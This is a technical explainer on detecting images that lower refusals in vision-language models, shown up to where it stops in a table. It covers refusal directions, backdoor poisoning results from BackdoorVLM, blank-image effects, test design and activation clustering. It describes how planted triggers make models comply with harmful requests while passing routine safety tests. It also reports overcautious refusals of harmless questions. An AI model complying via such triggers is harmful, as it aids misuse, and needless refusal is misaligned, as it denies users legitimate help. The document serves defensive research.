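# Detecting images that suppress refusals in vision-language models

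## How a vision-language model processes an image and refuses a request

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. For example, a user can photograph a fuse box and ask which switch controls the kitchen. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud, and a reply that declines is called a refusal. A model that refuses a harmful request sent as text alone may answer it when certain images are added, even if those images look innocent. A refusal-suppressing image is one that lowers the model's refusal rate across many harmful requests, compared with a control image.

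Machine-learning security researchers have studied a related problem for years, in which an attacker plants hidden triggers in a model during training. The best-known detection methods, activation clustering and the spectral signature test, look for traces of this tampering in the numbers a network computes internally. Whether these methods could also detect refusal-suppressing images depends on how such an image affects those numbers, so this section first explains how a model turns an image into a reply.

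### From the picture to the first word

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on VLMs, describes the usual design as having three parts: an image encoder, a projection layer and a language model. The encoder is a network already trained to represent images as vectors. It turns the image I into a list of vectors, v = E(I), roughly one for each small region. The language model cannot use these directly because it works on vectors that represent tokens, the short pieces into which it splits text. The projection layer therefore converts them, z = P(v). In recent models, this layer is a small network, sometimes a single linear map.

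It produces "visual tokens", which the language model processes the same way it processes words. Larger images produce more tokens. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Uncontrolled Variable* that the open model Qwen3-VL-8B turns an image of 256 by 256 pixels into 64 visual tokens and one of 1,536 by 1,536 into 2,304.

The visual tokens and the tokens of the question x form one sequence, which the language model passes through a stack of layers (32 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5). Every token has a vector at every layer, and these vectors are the model's activations. Each layer adds to a token's vector information from earlier positions, collected by a mechanism called attention, and the output of a small network that processes each position separately. Most of the studies below read the activations at the last position before the reply, where attention can gather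 information from both the image and the question.

After the final layer the model converts the vector at that last position into a score s(w) for every token w in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the first token of the reply:

p(w | x, I) = exp(s(w)) / Σᵤ exp(s(u))

The model picks a token, attaches it to the sequence and repeats the calculation for the next one. The probability of a whole reply y = (y₁, …, yₙ) is the product of these steps:

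p(y | x, I) = p(y₁ | x, I) · p(y₂ | y₁, x, I) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x, I)

The image I appears among the conditions in every factor, so it can alter any word of the reply, including the first.

### How training produces a refusal

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a VLM, each example holds an image I, an instruction x and the response y that the developer wants. The training adjusts the model's parameters to make the wanted responses more probable, by reducing the average of −log p(y | x, I). Safety fine-tuning uses examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and the training rewards the kind they prefer. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists safety fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from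 human feedback among the defences against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse.

A refusal is ordinary text that training has made probable. The model has no output reserved for refusals, so researchers have to recognise them from their wording. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) searched replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". This search doesn't show whether a reply without those phrases contains anything harmful, so the paper also used a separate safety classifier to judge the content.

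Something in the input can make a refusal less likely even when the request stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first token of the response can only be "Sorry", with a score of 3, or "Sure", with a score of 1. Softmax gives "Sorry" a probability of 88%. If something in the input lowers the score of "Sorry" by 2.5, its probability drops to 38%.

Later training can also weaken refusals. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on Faces, a narrow set of image examples. An automated judge scored their misalignment at about 41 on text-only questions and about 71 on questions with images, so testing with text alone would have badly underestimated the damage.

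### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues wanted to know where in the activations the difference between refusing and answering lies. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The subtraction gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position after the instruction, and they kept the one that worked best on further instructions. This vector, r, defines a direction in activation space. Taking the dot product of an activation with r, after scaling r to length one, reduces the activation's thousands of numbers to one that measures how far it lies along that direction.

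Arditi and colleagues found that this one direction controlled refusal in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Those models were text-only, and later work suggests that refusal is more complicated even in them. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction, read at the instruction, from a refusal direction, read just after it. On their account, a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the request is still represented as harmful in the activations.

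Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions with missing information. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B the typical value was only 0.4 to 0.6, but pushing the activations along any of the 11 directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same proportion. Removing the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on requests that a model declines for other reasons, such as missing information. The single direction is therefore useful for controlling safety refusals, but it describes refusal as a whole rather poorly.

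Researchers have since applied the idea to VLMs. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) estimates a refusal direction for each layer of Qwen3-VL from ordinary questions about pictures, and *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) uses such directions to strengthen refusals. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures where requests to locate something in a picture fall along the refusal axis before and after safety fine-tuning. In Qwen3-VL, the average harmful request moved from 0.23 to 0.56 and the average harmless one from 0.15 to 0.25, widening the gap between them from 0.08 to 0.31.

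### What an image does to the activations

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how pictures affect two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They prepared two versions of each request with nearly the same meaning, one with a picture and one with a caption instead. The unsafe set had 480 examples, which paired each of 160 instructions from the public benchmark MM-SafetyBench with three types of image. A safe set of the same size came from LLaVA's training data.

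At each layer they trained a linear probe, a classifier that draws one flat boundary through the activations, to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. On the text versions, the probe was right about 90% of the time in the middle layers. A separate probe trained on the picture versions was right about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then applied the text probe to the picture versions, and it labelled about 95% of the safe requests and about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe.

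Zou and colleagues also measured the direction in which the activations moved. They subtracted the average activation with captions from the average with pictures, then compared this shift with the direction from unsafe to safe text. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Blank images also produced a positive similarity, so part of the shift comes from the presence of any picture. Zou and colleagues conclude that an image moves the activations for a harmful request towards those for safe requests.

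Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, dispute that explanation. In data like Zou's, the text is harmless and the harm is in the picture, so a model may miss the harm because the picture is hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues instead kept the harmful wording in the text and added pictures. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the direction of greatest variance in the activations separated harmless requests from harmful ones, and the next direction separated refused requests from answered ones. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings. On this reading, the model still detects the harm but does not refuse, which fits the distinction that Zhao and colleagues drew in text-only models.

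To measure the effect, they subtract the activation without the image from the activation with it, project the difference onto the direction from refused to answered requests, and divide by its length. The result tended to exceed 0.3 for harmful requests that the model answered and to stay below 0.1 for harmless ones. There is also causal evidence. When Wei and colleagues pushed the activations of refused requests along the same direction, the model gave harmful answers to 67.7% to 80.1% of them.

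This dispute matters for detection because, if Zou and colleagues are right, a harmful request with an effective image produces activations like those of harmless requests, which leaves a test on activations little to distinguish them by. If Wei and colleagues are right, the activations fall in a separate region. Their set-up more closely matches a refusal-suppressing image, since the request stays openly harmful and only the picture is new. But many of their pictures showed the harmful subject or spelled it out, and the shift in activations shrank as they added more noise to the pictures, so an innocent-looking image might cause a smaller shift.

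Failures to refuse seem to start partly at the projection layer. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) traces the visual tokens of harmful images through Qwen2-VL. When the attack succeeded, those tokens lay far from the region that unsafe words occupy in the language model.

Models also differ in how they respond to an added image. Zhang and colleagues attached one blank white image to every request and recorded only behaviour. In the open model Pixtral-12B, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 48% to 81%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went in the other direction, refusing 63% of a set of sensitive but harmless questions, up from 12%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The activation studies that found a shift towards compliance mainly used LLaVA-1.5 and models of similar age, and Zhang and colleagues' results are a good reason not to assume that the same shift occurs in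 untested VLMs.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In a common example, the attacker targets a network that reads road signs by putting a small sticker, the planted trigger, on some of the stop signs in the training photographs and labelling those photographs "speed limit". The trained network reads ordinary stop signs correctly and passes routine tests, but it reads a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. The poisoning rate, written ε, is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered.

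The same method can suppress refusals. In one test in *BackdoorVLM*, about 1% of the fine-tuning examples taught LLaVA-1.5-7B to comply with harmful requests whenever a faint pattern overlaid the image. The attack succeeded in 95.4% of trials with the pattern and in none without it. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the success rates were 69.0% with the pattern and 5.6% without it.

An image that carries such a pattern suppresses refusals because the model was trained on poisoned examples, which can be looked for in the training data. The blank canvas that made Pixtral-12B less likely to refuse did not require any tampering with training, and neither does an optimised perturbation. This is a change to an image that an attacker computes against a model that has already been trained.

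### How to score a detector

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a detector examines 1,000 images, of which 100 suppress refusals.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-suppressing image | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary image | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true positive rate is the share of refusal-suppressing images that the detector flags, here 90/100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary images that it flags, here 45/900, or 5%. Treated as a detector of unsafe requests with pictures, the text-trained probe of Zou and colleagues had a true positive rate of about 30% and a false positive rate of about 5%.

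F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and precision, the share of flags that are correct. In the table, precision is 90/135, or 67%, and F1 is 0.77. Unlike the true and false positive rates, F1 depends on the mix of images. With 9,900 ordinary images instead of 900, the same detector would raise 495 false alarms and its F1 would fall to 0.26.

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an image counts as suspect. A lower threshold catches more refusal-suppressing images but also flags more ordinary ones. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random refusal-suppressing image scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Wei and colleagues report values above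 0.85 in the middle and deep layers when they use their direction to tell answered harmful requests from refused ones. Two detectors with the same AUROC can still catch very different shares of refusal-suppressing images at a false positive rate of 1%, which may be the highest rate that a service handling millions of ordinary images can tolerate.

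## Which images lower refusals, and how the effect is measured

Scoring a detector requires first establishing which images lower refusals. That takes exact definitions of "innocuous-looking" and "systematically reduces refusals", and an experiment that applies them.

### What counts as innocuous-looking

An image looks innocuous if people who don't know it is under suspicion find nothing harmful or odd in it. To check this, a tester can mix suspect images with ordinary ones and ask several people to mark any that show something dangerous, contain instructions or seem doctored. The suspect images count as innocuous if people mark them no more often than the ordinary ones.

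This definition concerns what people see, not how much the pixels were changed. A defender usually can't measure that change because doing so requires the original picture. Optimised perturbations can easily meet the definition. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), altered pictures that made LLaVA-1.5-7B more compliant had a structural similarity of 0.99 to their originals, on a scale where 1 means identical.

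A refusal-suppressing image leaves the whole request in the text, so an image that conveys part of the request does not count. Zou and colleagues note that the success rate of attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B rose by about 28% when a picture conveyed the harmful content in place of words.

### What counts as systematically reducing refusals

The second definition needs a particular model, a fixed set of N harmful requests x₁, …, x_N, and a control image C. Let r(x, I) be 1 if the model refuses request x when image I accompanies it, and 0 otherwise. The refusal rate with image I, and the effect D of that image, are then

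R(I) = (1/N) Σᵢ r(xᵢ, I)

D(I) = R(C) − R(I)

An image systematically reduces refusals if the drop in refusal rate, D(I), reaches a margin the tester chose beforehand, say 10 percentage points, and is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop should also appear on requests not used to find the image, and in more than one category of harm. Otherwise the image may only affect a few borderline requests.

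The margin is in percentage points because ratios can mislead when refusals are rare. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same moral dilemmas as text and as images. The model declined 1.06% of them as text and 0.51% as images, so the rate halved, but D is about half a point. The dilemmas were also not harmful requests.

Whether an image counts as suppressing refusals depends on the control. Pixtral-12B gives more harmful answers when any request arrives with a blank white square, so if the control is no image at all, many ordinary photographs might count as suppressing refusals in that model. If the control is a blank image, a photograph counts only if it lowers refusals more than the blank image does. Blank images also differ in their effect on refusals. Zhang and colleagues asked models sensitive but harmless questions,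 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher with a black square attached than with a white one of the same size. Enlarging a blank square from 256 to 1,536 pixels a side raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate by 16 points. A good control therefore has the same dimensions as the suspect image and a similar overall appearance. For a photograph with an overlay, the best control is the same photograph without the overlay.

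### Three causes, and the evidence each leaves

An image that meets both definitions may lower refusals because of a planted trigger or an optimised perturbation, or without any deliberate manipulation. Li and colleagues distinguish the first two by the attacker's access. Poisoning requires access to the training set, while a perturbation requires access only to the input, although an attacker with a full copy of the model can compute the perturbation more directly.

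| Cause | In the training data | In the weights | In the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | Poisoned examples | A learned link between trigger and compliance | The trigger |
| Optimised perturbation | Nothing | Nothing | Altered pixels |
| Ordinary picture | No poisoned examples | A weakness left by normal training | Nothing unusual |

A defender does not always have access to all three places. A company that fine-tunes its own model has the training data and can search it for poisoned examples. A company that downloads a finished model has only the weights, and the link may be in more than one part of them. In *BackdoorVLM*, a small patch worked as a trigger with a 97.1% success rate whether the attacker's examples changed only the image encoder or only the language model. An inspection of just one of these parts could therefore miss the backdoor. A company that rents access to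 a model sees neither the data nor the weights and can examine only the image and the reply.

The evidence for the third cause comes mostly from tests with blank images. When Zhang and colleagues attached a white square to 100 harmful requests, LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful answers rose from 37% to 76%. The replies to 39 requests changed from safe to harmful, and none changed from harmful to safe. Wei and colleagues had earlier measured a rise of 28 points in the same model. Nobody had tampered with the model, so the weakness must come from its ordinary training.

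Zhang and colleagues tested blank squares, line drawings and a typed caption, but list natural photographs as untested, so their experiments do not show that one photograph can lower refusals more than others. Much of a blank square's effect would disappear in a comparison with a matched control, because the control would lower refusals too. Whether some ordinary pictures lower refusals much more than the rest is an open question, and anyone searching for refusal-suppressing images would have to answer it separately for each model.

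Two experiments can help separate the causes. One is to show the image to a copy of the model from before the suspect training. If the image has no effect there, the later training probably created the effect. This is not conclusive, because a perturbation computed against the later model might also fail on the earlier one. The other experiment is to replace the image with a new photograph of the same scene. An ordinary picture that works because of what it shows should keep most of its effect, while an optimised perturbation should lose its effect because it depends on exact pixel values. Compressing or resizing the original file is a weaker check, because *Seeing No Evil* reports that its perturbations withstand common image transformations.

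### Cases that strain the definitions

An attacker can train a model to comply whenever a particular photograph accompanies a harmful request. The trigger is the entire photograph, rather than a sticker or pattern added to it. Someone who has only the photograph cannot tell that it is a trigger, because it is an ordinary photograph. It is still a planted trigger, since it works only on the model that the attacker trained. The training data would contain many copies of the photograph, each paired with an answer that the model should have refused to give, so a search for duplicate images would probably find it.

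Triggers can also arise by accident. If one kind of picture often appears next to one kind of text in web data, a model may learn the link without any attacker, as researchers found in CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images. The word "backdoor" implies that someone planted the behaviour, so an accidental trigger for compliance would belong with the ordinary pictures. In the training data, though, it would look much like a planted trigger, because both would appear as a group of examples that share a visual feature and an unusual response. A detector that searches training data might therefore flag it, which is a success for the defender even if no test can tell whether the trigger was planted.

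Images containing written instructions are easier to classify because a person can read the text, so the image does not look innocuous, and the text changes what the user is asking. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that moving harmful requests word for word from the text prompt into an image raised their success rate by an average of 11.6 percentage points. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) found average success rates of 21% for harmful pictures without text, 35% for images of text and 40% for images that combined the two. A test for refusal-suppressing images should use text-recognition software to set aside images containing instructions, or they will dominate the results. The software also catches writing too small or faint for a person to notice, which would otherwise pass as innocuous.

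Not all text in an image works as an instruction. One image that Zhang and colleagues attached was a typed caption about a mountain landscape, unrelated to any request. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of sensitive but harmless questions by 60 points, compared with 32 for a blank image of the same size. So the check should test whether the text is an instruction to the model or part of the request.

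The hardest case is an image that works only together with a phrase. *BackdoorVLM* includes backdoors whose triggers combine an image part and a text part. Models trained on the basic version of these backdoors learned to respond only to the phrase. With one such trigger, LLaVA-1.5-7B complied 99.9% of the time given the phrase alone and never given the image alone. But when the training data also included examples with only one part, each paired with the normal response, another of these triggers succeeded 99.3% of the time with both parts and at most 0.1% of the time with either part alone. By the definition above, the image in that backdoor has no effect unless the fixed set of requests contains the phrase.

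### BackdoorVLM's results

*BackdoorVLM* gives the most complete figures for planted images that suppress refusals. Its training set had about 20,000 clean examples, and for each jailbreak test the researchers added about 200 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of about 1%. Further examples paired harmful requests that lacked the trigger with refusals, to teach the model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The researchers fine-tuned the language model and the projection layer and left the image encoder unchanged.

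The table gives the percentage of harmful test requests that each model answered.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5-7B, with trigger | LLaVA-1.5-7B, without | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with trigger | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 99.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Faint overlay | 95.4 | 0.0 | 69.0 | 5.6 |
| Small patch | 32.3 | 26.1 | 37.2 | 15.4 |
| Wave pattern | 31.0 | 28.2 | 34.6 | 13.3 |
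| None (untouched model) | – | 35.6 | – | 7.5 |

The unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B already answered 35.6% of the requests (bottom row), so the small patch's 32.3% success rate doesn't by itself show that the attack partly worked. It is fairer to compare the poisoned model's two columns, where the patch made a difference of 6 points. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which starts out much safer, the same patch made a difference of 22 points.

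The whole photograph and the overlay succeeded where the patch failed, probably because they cover most or all of the picture and are easier to learn from 200 examples. At a higher poisoning rate of about 5%, the patch succeeded on LLaVA-1.5-7B more than 97% of the time, whichever parts of the model the researchers trained. The wave pattern succeeded only 66% of the time.

Routine safety tests would not have revealed the poisoning. When the trigger was the overlay or the whole photograph, the poisoned LLaVA refused every harmful request that came without the trigger, while the original model answered more than a third of them. The poisoned model looked safer because of the extra refusals in its training data. Its score on questions about pictures fell only from 76.7 to about 75.2, so an ordinary test of ability would have missed the poisoning too.

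All these figures come from a crude test in which the researchers searched replies for two stock openings. In the training data, every compliant answer began with "Sure, here is" and every refusal with "I'm sorry, but". The search works well for models that learned these openings. It is less reliable for models not trained on this data, which may comply or refuse in other words, and it does not measure whether a reply is harmful.

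*BackdoorVLM* tests only attacks. Its limitations section lists effective detection of poisoned data among the features the benchmark does not yet support, so the percentages above don't show how many poisoned examples a defender would have caught.

### A behavioural test

The most direct way to find out whether an image suppresses refusals is to attach it to requests and see whether the model refuses less often. Zhang and colleagues' test is a good example to follow, although they designed it to study the effect of attaching any image at all.

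The tester first chooses a fixed set of requests. It must include harmful requests, and adding harmless ones helps show whether the image changes the model's judgement of harm or its behaviour in general. Both kinds should cover many topics. Zhang and colleagues took their first 100 sensitive questions from the top of a benchmark file, then discovered that the file was sorted by category, so they had sampled only deception and harassment. When they repeated the test with 30 questions from each of ten categories, the blank image raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate by between 20 points, for unethical conduct, and 80 points, for deception.

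The form of the requests also matters, because an image that suppresses refusals of one style of request may have no effect on another, or the opposite effect. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a blank image cut the rate of harmful answers to plainly worded requests from 17% to 7%. When the researchers rewrote the same requests as computer code, the blank image seemed to raise the rate from 63% to 73%, though the increase fell just short of statistical significance.

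Each request then goes to the model four times with identical wording: with no image, with a blank image, with a matched control and with the suspect image. Comparing the first two shows the effect of attaching any image, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the suspect image. All four versions should run at the same time. Hosted models can give different replies to the same input even with randomness set to zero, and the model behind a service can change from week to week. Even on their own servers, Zhang and colleagues got refusal rates of 51%, 54% and 53% from Qwen3-VL-8B when they ran the same questions three times without an image.

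Because each request appears in every version, the tester can compare replies in pairs. Requests that the model refuses both times, or answers both times, say nothing about the difference between two images. That leaves the requests where the outcome changed. If the images had the same effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. McNemar's test uses this to calculate how surprising the observed split is. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and the white square, all 39 changes went towards harm, and the probability of a split that lopsided is

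2 × (1/2)³⁹ ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹²

where the factor of 2 allows for a result equally extreme in the other direction.

Testers should record separately whether the model declined and whether its reply would help someone do harm. When asked about phishing without an image, one model warned that this was illegal and unethical, then answered. With the blank image, it skipped the warning and began "Here is a detailed guide:". A refusal count would treat these replies the same. Qwen3-VL-8B sometimes refused in its first sentence but still supplied the harmful material. A search for stock refusal phrases would count such a reply as a refusal. An image could change how often a model warns before answering, or refuses and then answers anyway, without changing the refusal rate.

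Zhang and colleagues applied the method in August 2026 to four hosted models, none of which was its developer's largest. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | No image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 | 13 |

In three of the four models, a blank image made the model more careful, the opposite of what happens in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Pixtral-12B. The drops in harmful answers were statistically significant for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but the changes in the other two models were not. An outside group made these measurements using only a blank square, so some other picture might still lower refusals in the same models. The blank square is the baseline for testing such a picture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave harmful answers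 18% of the time with no image and 0% with a blank one, so an image that raised the rate from 0% to 18% would appear to have no effect if it were compared only with the no-image test.

### Errors by the judge

Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so researchers usually have another model judge them. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters. They collected 2,080 replies from two text-only models under two kinds of attack and had eight automatic judges score every reply: a search for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers, and GPT-4o with four sets of instructions. One researcher also labelled the 1,040 replies to one of the attacks by hand.

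That attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to one model and 5.0% to the other, according to the human labels. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The judges agreed unanimously on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that the human had labelled as successes.

OpenAI's moderation classifier marked 34 of one model's replies as harmful that the human labeller had not, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. It takes only the reply as input, without the request, so it can mistake a refusal that mentions a bomb for dangerous content. The classifier from the benchmark HarmBench missed 21 of the 48 successes, many of them fake news or fake reviews. As a result, the two classifiers gave opposite rankings of the two models' vulnerability, while the human labels showed hardly any difference. The cut-off for success can matter as much as the choice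 of judge. One set of GPT-4o scores from 1 to 5 gave a success rate of 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

For a test of images, an error that affects both versions equally does limited damage. Suppose that the judge recognises a share s of true refusals and mistakes a share f of other replies for refusals. The refusal rate it reports is sR + f(1 − R), and the difference between two images comes out as

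D_measured = (s − f) · D

For example, if s = 95% and f = 5%, a true drop of 10 points is measured as 9. The judge's errors shrink the measured effect but do not create one. This is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found when they scored stored replies with three judges. The judges gave rates of harmful answers that differed by a factor of two to four, but the direction and rough size of every difference between images stayed the same.

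If a suspect image makes the model write more stories or polite openings, a judge may misread replies in one version more often than in the other and report a drop in refusals that isn't there. The remedy is to have people label a sample from every version without knowing which image went with which reply. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) made a similar check of its main judge, Llama Guard 3, against two human raters. The judge agreed with them on 94.8% of 97 replies, and in all five errors it labeled a reply compliant when both raters had judged it safe. This bias is tolerable only if it is equally strong in every version.

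### How many requests a test needs

The calculations here are illustrations with invented refusal rates. Suppose that a model refuses 90% of harmful requests with the control image and 80% with the suspect one. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. If each image gets its own set of requests, the number needed per image is

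n = [z₁ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.8 and p̄ is their average, 0.85. The values z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The result is n = 199, or about 200 requests per image.

Smaller effects require many more requests, about 690 for a drop from 90% to 85%. An imperfect judge also raises the number. With the error rates from the illustration above, detecting the 10-point drop takes about 290 requests instead of 200. Using the same requests for both images can greatly reduce the number needed. With McNemar's test, about 80 requests are enough if every reply that changes goes from refusal to compliance, but there is no saving if the replies to the two images are unrelated.

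A defender who searches a whole collection needs a stricter threshold. With a 5% risk of a false finding per image, 10,000 harmless images would yield about 500 false findings, half of them apparent drops in refusals. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of images, which keeps the risk of even one false finding in the whole search below 5%. This raises z₁ to 4.56 and n to about 740, so the defender would have to collect and score about 7.4 million replies.

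Testing in two stages takes fewer replies. Suppose the tester first sends 50 requests with each image and keeps the images for which the model fails to refuse at least 8. That keeps about 81% of the images that lower refusals to 80%, and about 12% of the harmless ones. If nearly all 10,000 images are harmless, about 1,220 go on to a second test, which uses new requests and needs about 620 per image after its own correction. The total falls to roughly 1.3 million replies, but the chance of catching an image that lowers refusals to 80% drops from 80% to about 65%, because the image has to pass both stages.

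Strong backdoors take far fewer requests to find. The overlay turned nearly every refusal by the poisoned LLaVA-1.5-7B into an answer. Nineteen changes in the same direction are enough for significance under McNemar's test, even after correcting for 10,000 images, so 22 requests per image, or 220,000 replies in total, would almost certainly expose that trigger. This works only if one of the 10,000 images contains the overlay. A defender who has never seen the trigger can't test it this way and has to look for its traces in the training data or the weights.

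## Activation clustering

Activation clustering is a way to search training data for poisoned examples without knowing the trigger. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They designed it for classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes.

The backdoored road-sign network, for example, labels an ordinary speed limit sign "speed limit" because it detects the features of a speed limit sign, but it gives a doctored stop sign the same label because it detects the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Chen and colleagues reasoned that this difference should be visible in the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the network outputs a class.

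### The algorithm

The defender first trains the network on the untrusted data, including any poison, because the activations can reveal a backdoor only if the network has learned it. The defender then runs every training example through the network, records the activations of the last hidden layer and groups them by class. The remaining steps treat each class separately.

Distances between points become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, so the next step reduces each activation to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, a method for finding directions along which the data vary independently. Chen and colleagues got about the same results with 6 or 14 numbers.

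An algorithm called k-means then divides the points of a class into k clusters, here two. It starts with two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the points and their centres,

S = Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − cᵢ‖²

where aᵢ is the shortened activation of example i and cᵢ is the centre of its cluster.

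With k = 2 the algorithm always returns two clusters, even if the class contains no poison. Chen and colleagues therefore propose three ways to judge the clusters.

- **Exclusionary reclassification** trains a new network without one cluster and uses it to classify the examples left out. Clean examples should mostly get their own label again. Stop signs with stickers should mostly come out as stop signs, because the new network never learned what the sticker means. The score is l/p, where l counts the examples that get their own label and p counts those that fall into the most common other class. A score below 1 marks the cluster as poisoned.
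- **Relative size** relies on the observation that a clean class tends to split into two clusters of similar size. A defender who assumes that an attacker has altered at most 15% of a class can flag any cluster smaller than that.
- **The silhouette score** measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each point, let d₁ be the average distance to the other points in its cluster and d₂ the average distance to the points in the other cluster. The point's score is (d₂ − d₁) / max(d₁, d₂), and the class gets the average over all its points. A score near 1 means two tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means that they run into each other.

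### Results on small classifiers

The first experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues inverted a few pixels in the corner of some images and labelled each one as the next digit up, so a marked 3 was labelled "4". At 10% poison, activation clustering sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly. The same procedure on raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so the separation came from what the network had learned, not just from the visible mark. At 33% poison, the raw-pixel figure rose to 90.8%, an early sign that the method depends strongly on the share of poison.

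The second dataset, LISA, contains road signs cropped from video taken by a moving car. The trigger was a picture of a sticky note, which the researchers added to stop signs that they labelled as speed limits. Clustering found every poisoned example without a false alarm when the poison made up 15% or 33% of the class. There is no result for smaller shares because the network did not learn the backdoor at 10% or below.

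For a text classifier, the researchers added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. Detection was again perfect at 10% poison. The most prominent words in the smaller cluster included the signature, "good" and "fun", and the last two are odd for negative reviews. A person could confirm the poisoning by reading a few examples.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether natural variety in a class would mislead the algorithm. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with marked 4s, 5s and 6s. They also poisoned the varied class of warning signs with stop signs and speed limits. Accuracy was at least 99.9% in both cases. They argue that the network had learned to tell a 4 from the merged class but never needed to tell a 7 from an 8, because both had the same label.

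The table shows how the three tests performed on six of the ten classes that Chen and colleagues examined, each in a poisoned and a clean version.

| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned / clean | Reclassification score, poisoned / clean | Silhouette, poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 15% / 42% | 0 / 8.92 | 0.33 / 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.01 / 8.35 | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Digits 7–9 merged | 15% / 30% | 0.01 / 23.74 | 0.15 / 0.11 |
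| Speed limit signs | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 3.54 | 0.13 / 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0 / 5.83 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.01 / 315.5 | 0.30 / 0.07 |

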